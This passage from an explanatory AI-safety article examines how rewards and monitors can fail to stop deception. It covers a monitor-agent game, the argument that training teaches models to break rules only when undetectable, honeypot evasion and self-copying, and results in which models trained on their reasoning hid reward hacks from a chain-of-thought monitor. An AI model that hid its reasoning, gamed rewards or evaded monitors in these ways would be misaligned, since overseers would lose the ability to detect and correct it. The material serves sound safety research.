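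A transcript can also end too early. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who misjudge how an interaction will affect them later, such as a user who rates advice before acting on it. Even a complete transcript wouldn't solve this, because the consequences come after the conversation.

### Rewarding a monitor for finding deception

Another approach gives part of the judging to a model that reads more than the person does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, describe a game between an agent and a monitor. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A verifier then scores the monitor's statement:

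- +c if it correctly exposes a deception for which the record contains evidence,
- 0 if it correctly reports no deception,
- −c if it is wrong or unsupported.

The monitor maximizes this score. The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ times the score, so a proven deception costs it λc.

Suppose the verifier is perfect and at least one truly optimal policy involves no deception. Li and colleagues prove that if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's errors, then the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate in every equilibrium of the game. That gain is (J_obs − J) for the deceptive policy minus (J_obs − J) for the honest optimum.

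In the CUDA case with 50% success, suppressing errors gains 1.5 in this way. If only hidden failures count as deception, the expected penalty is 0.5λc, so the theorem requires λc to be above 3. Comparing the two policies directly shows that any λc above 2 is enough to make normal logging better, since suppressing errors is worth 4.5 − 0.5λc to the agent after the penalty and normal logging is worth 3.5.

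For an imperfect verifier, the theorem requires every statement's average score to be within c/2 of the correct score. Under a perfect verifier, a correct statement scores at least c more than an incorrect one, and errors this small can't eliminate that difference. The penalties must also remain large enough. This is demanding because it covers every possible episode, including the rare ones that an agent might learn to seek out.

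Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% relative to the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher on search tasks and 39.8% higher on shopping tasks. The advantage persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. The method lets the reward depend on the full record of actions instead of only what the evaluator sees, but facts missing from that record still can't affect the reward.

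### Learning not to get caught

These theorems identify policies that tie or score higher under a given reward, but they don't determine what a capable model will learn in training. Some AI safety researchers use the term "behaviorist rewards" for rewards that depend only on a system's external behavior and its effects. They expect all such rewards to produce systems that scheme, meaning that they appear cooperative while looking for chances to misbehave unnoticed. This class is wider than the transcript-only class, because a behaviorist reward could use facts that no log records.

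The argument is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because nobody can detect every violation. Training sometimes rewards breaking a rule, but it consistently rewards the strategy of breaking the rule only when nobody will notice. Over time, the argument goes, the system adopts this strategy as a goal. It may then pursue that goal far outside its training tasks, for example by copying itself to other computers if it is sure it won't be caught.

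Suppose one episode in ten offers a chance to break a rule, and a fifth of those chances are undetectable. The reward is 1 for an undetected violation and -10 for a detected one. The table shows the average reward per episode.

| Policy | A fifth of chances undetectable | All violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Never break the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Break it at every chance | −0.78 | −1 |
| Break it only when undetectable | 0.02 | 0 |

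Selective cheating is the best of the three policies when detection is imperfect, and it ties with honesty when detection is perfect, because the two then behave identically throughout training. These rankings follow from arithmetic, but whether training would find the extra 0.02, or which of the two tied policies it would produce, depends on the learning algorithm and the starting model. The argument's proponents accept that it is not conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment.

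One could try to prevent the problem with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. The proponents expect a capable system to learn which opportunities are fake. They compare it to a prisoner who has been caught and punished after several escape attempts, but who would still leave if a riot left the gate open and unguarded. In the table, honeypots lower the reward for breaking the rule at every chance, but a policy that recognizes all of them loses no reward.

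Training might also favor "never break the rule" because it is simpler. Simplicity could decide between policies that earn exactly the same reward, but selective cheating earns slightly more whenever some violations increase reward and go undetected. The proponents add that game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

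A different proposal, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), shortens the training horizon. An overseer rewards each step according to how useful it seems for the long run, and the system doesn't learn from later outcomes. A secret plan whose benefits come much later therefore earns no reward. One critic of the pessimistic argument points out that ordinary training also covers a limited, currently short, period. Proponents of the argument reply that people plan far beyond their own experience. A ten-year-old, for example, can have a 30-year career plan. They reject MONA mainly because they expect it to make systems less capable. They also suspect that it could produce long-term goals by accident, but the critic notes that this shows only that scheming might happen.

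Overseers could also improve along with the system they judge. The proponents first objected that AI overseers would be imperfect and might themselves scheme. The critic answered that overseers need only be good enough that the system can't systematically exploit them, and that people could start with a trustworthy overseer and use each generation to help check the next. The proponents accepted that better overseers might keep a system from drifting far, and rewrote that part of the argument. They maintain that the system would still want to break the rules if it were certain it wouldn't be caught. The disagreement is therefore partly about motives that may never show in behavior, and it can't be settled by showing that different motives earn the same reward.

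### Rewards that read the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reward function that also takes this text as input could distinguish policies that give the same answers but state different reasons.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4o to look for reward hacking, meaning ways of earning reward without doing the intended task, while they trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught much more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. The reasoning model often wrote outright how it planned to subvert the task.

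Once the reward depends on the reasoning, the model can earn more by changing what it writes. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and passing earns 1. Without a penalty, a shortcut earns 1 whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning. With a penalty of 1 for mentioning shortcuts, an openly stated shortcut earns 0, a silent one still earns 1, and an honest attempt averages 0.6. The silent shortcut, previously tied with the open one, is now the only optimal behavior.

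Google observed this pattern in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward function's input included the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

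If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The drop in the use of hacking terms was therefore a very poor guide to how often the model hacked.

In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking, because models can learn to hack more whenever hacking earns reward. The result also comes from one small training run, so it doesn't rule out every reward that depends on the reasoning. If a reward could detect unmentioned hacks from the solutions, including those this reward failed to detect, the model would no longer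 benefit from leaving them out of its reasoning.

A reward could also depend on the model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while producing text. Two models that write the same words, including their reasoning, could then receive different rewards. Some proponents of the pessimistic argument find the idea promising because they believe human drives to follow norms respond to thoughts as well as actions.

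The same difficulty can arise when the reward uses activations. Suppose a detector scores dishonesty from a model's activations, and the reward depends only on that score and the transcript. Two models with the same joint distribution of scores and transcripts then get the same expected reward, even if only one is honest. If the detector makes mistakes, training can favor a dishonest model whose activations it scores as honest. One commenter on the argument said that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" describes this reward too, because fooling the detector is another way of getting away with it. The proponents partly agree, and note that some rewards on internal states, such as rewards for curiosity, don't discourage scheming. It is an empirical question how much harder it is for training to disguise activations than to change written reasoning, and the Gemini result concerns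 only writing.
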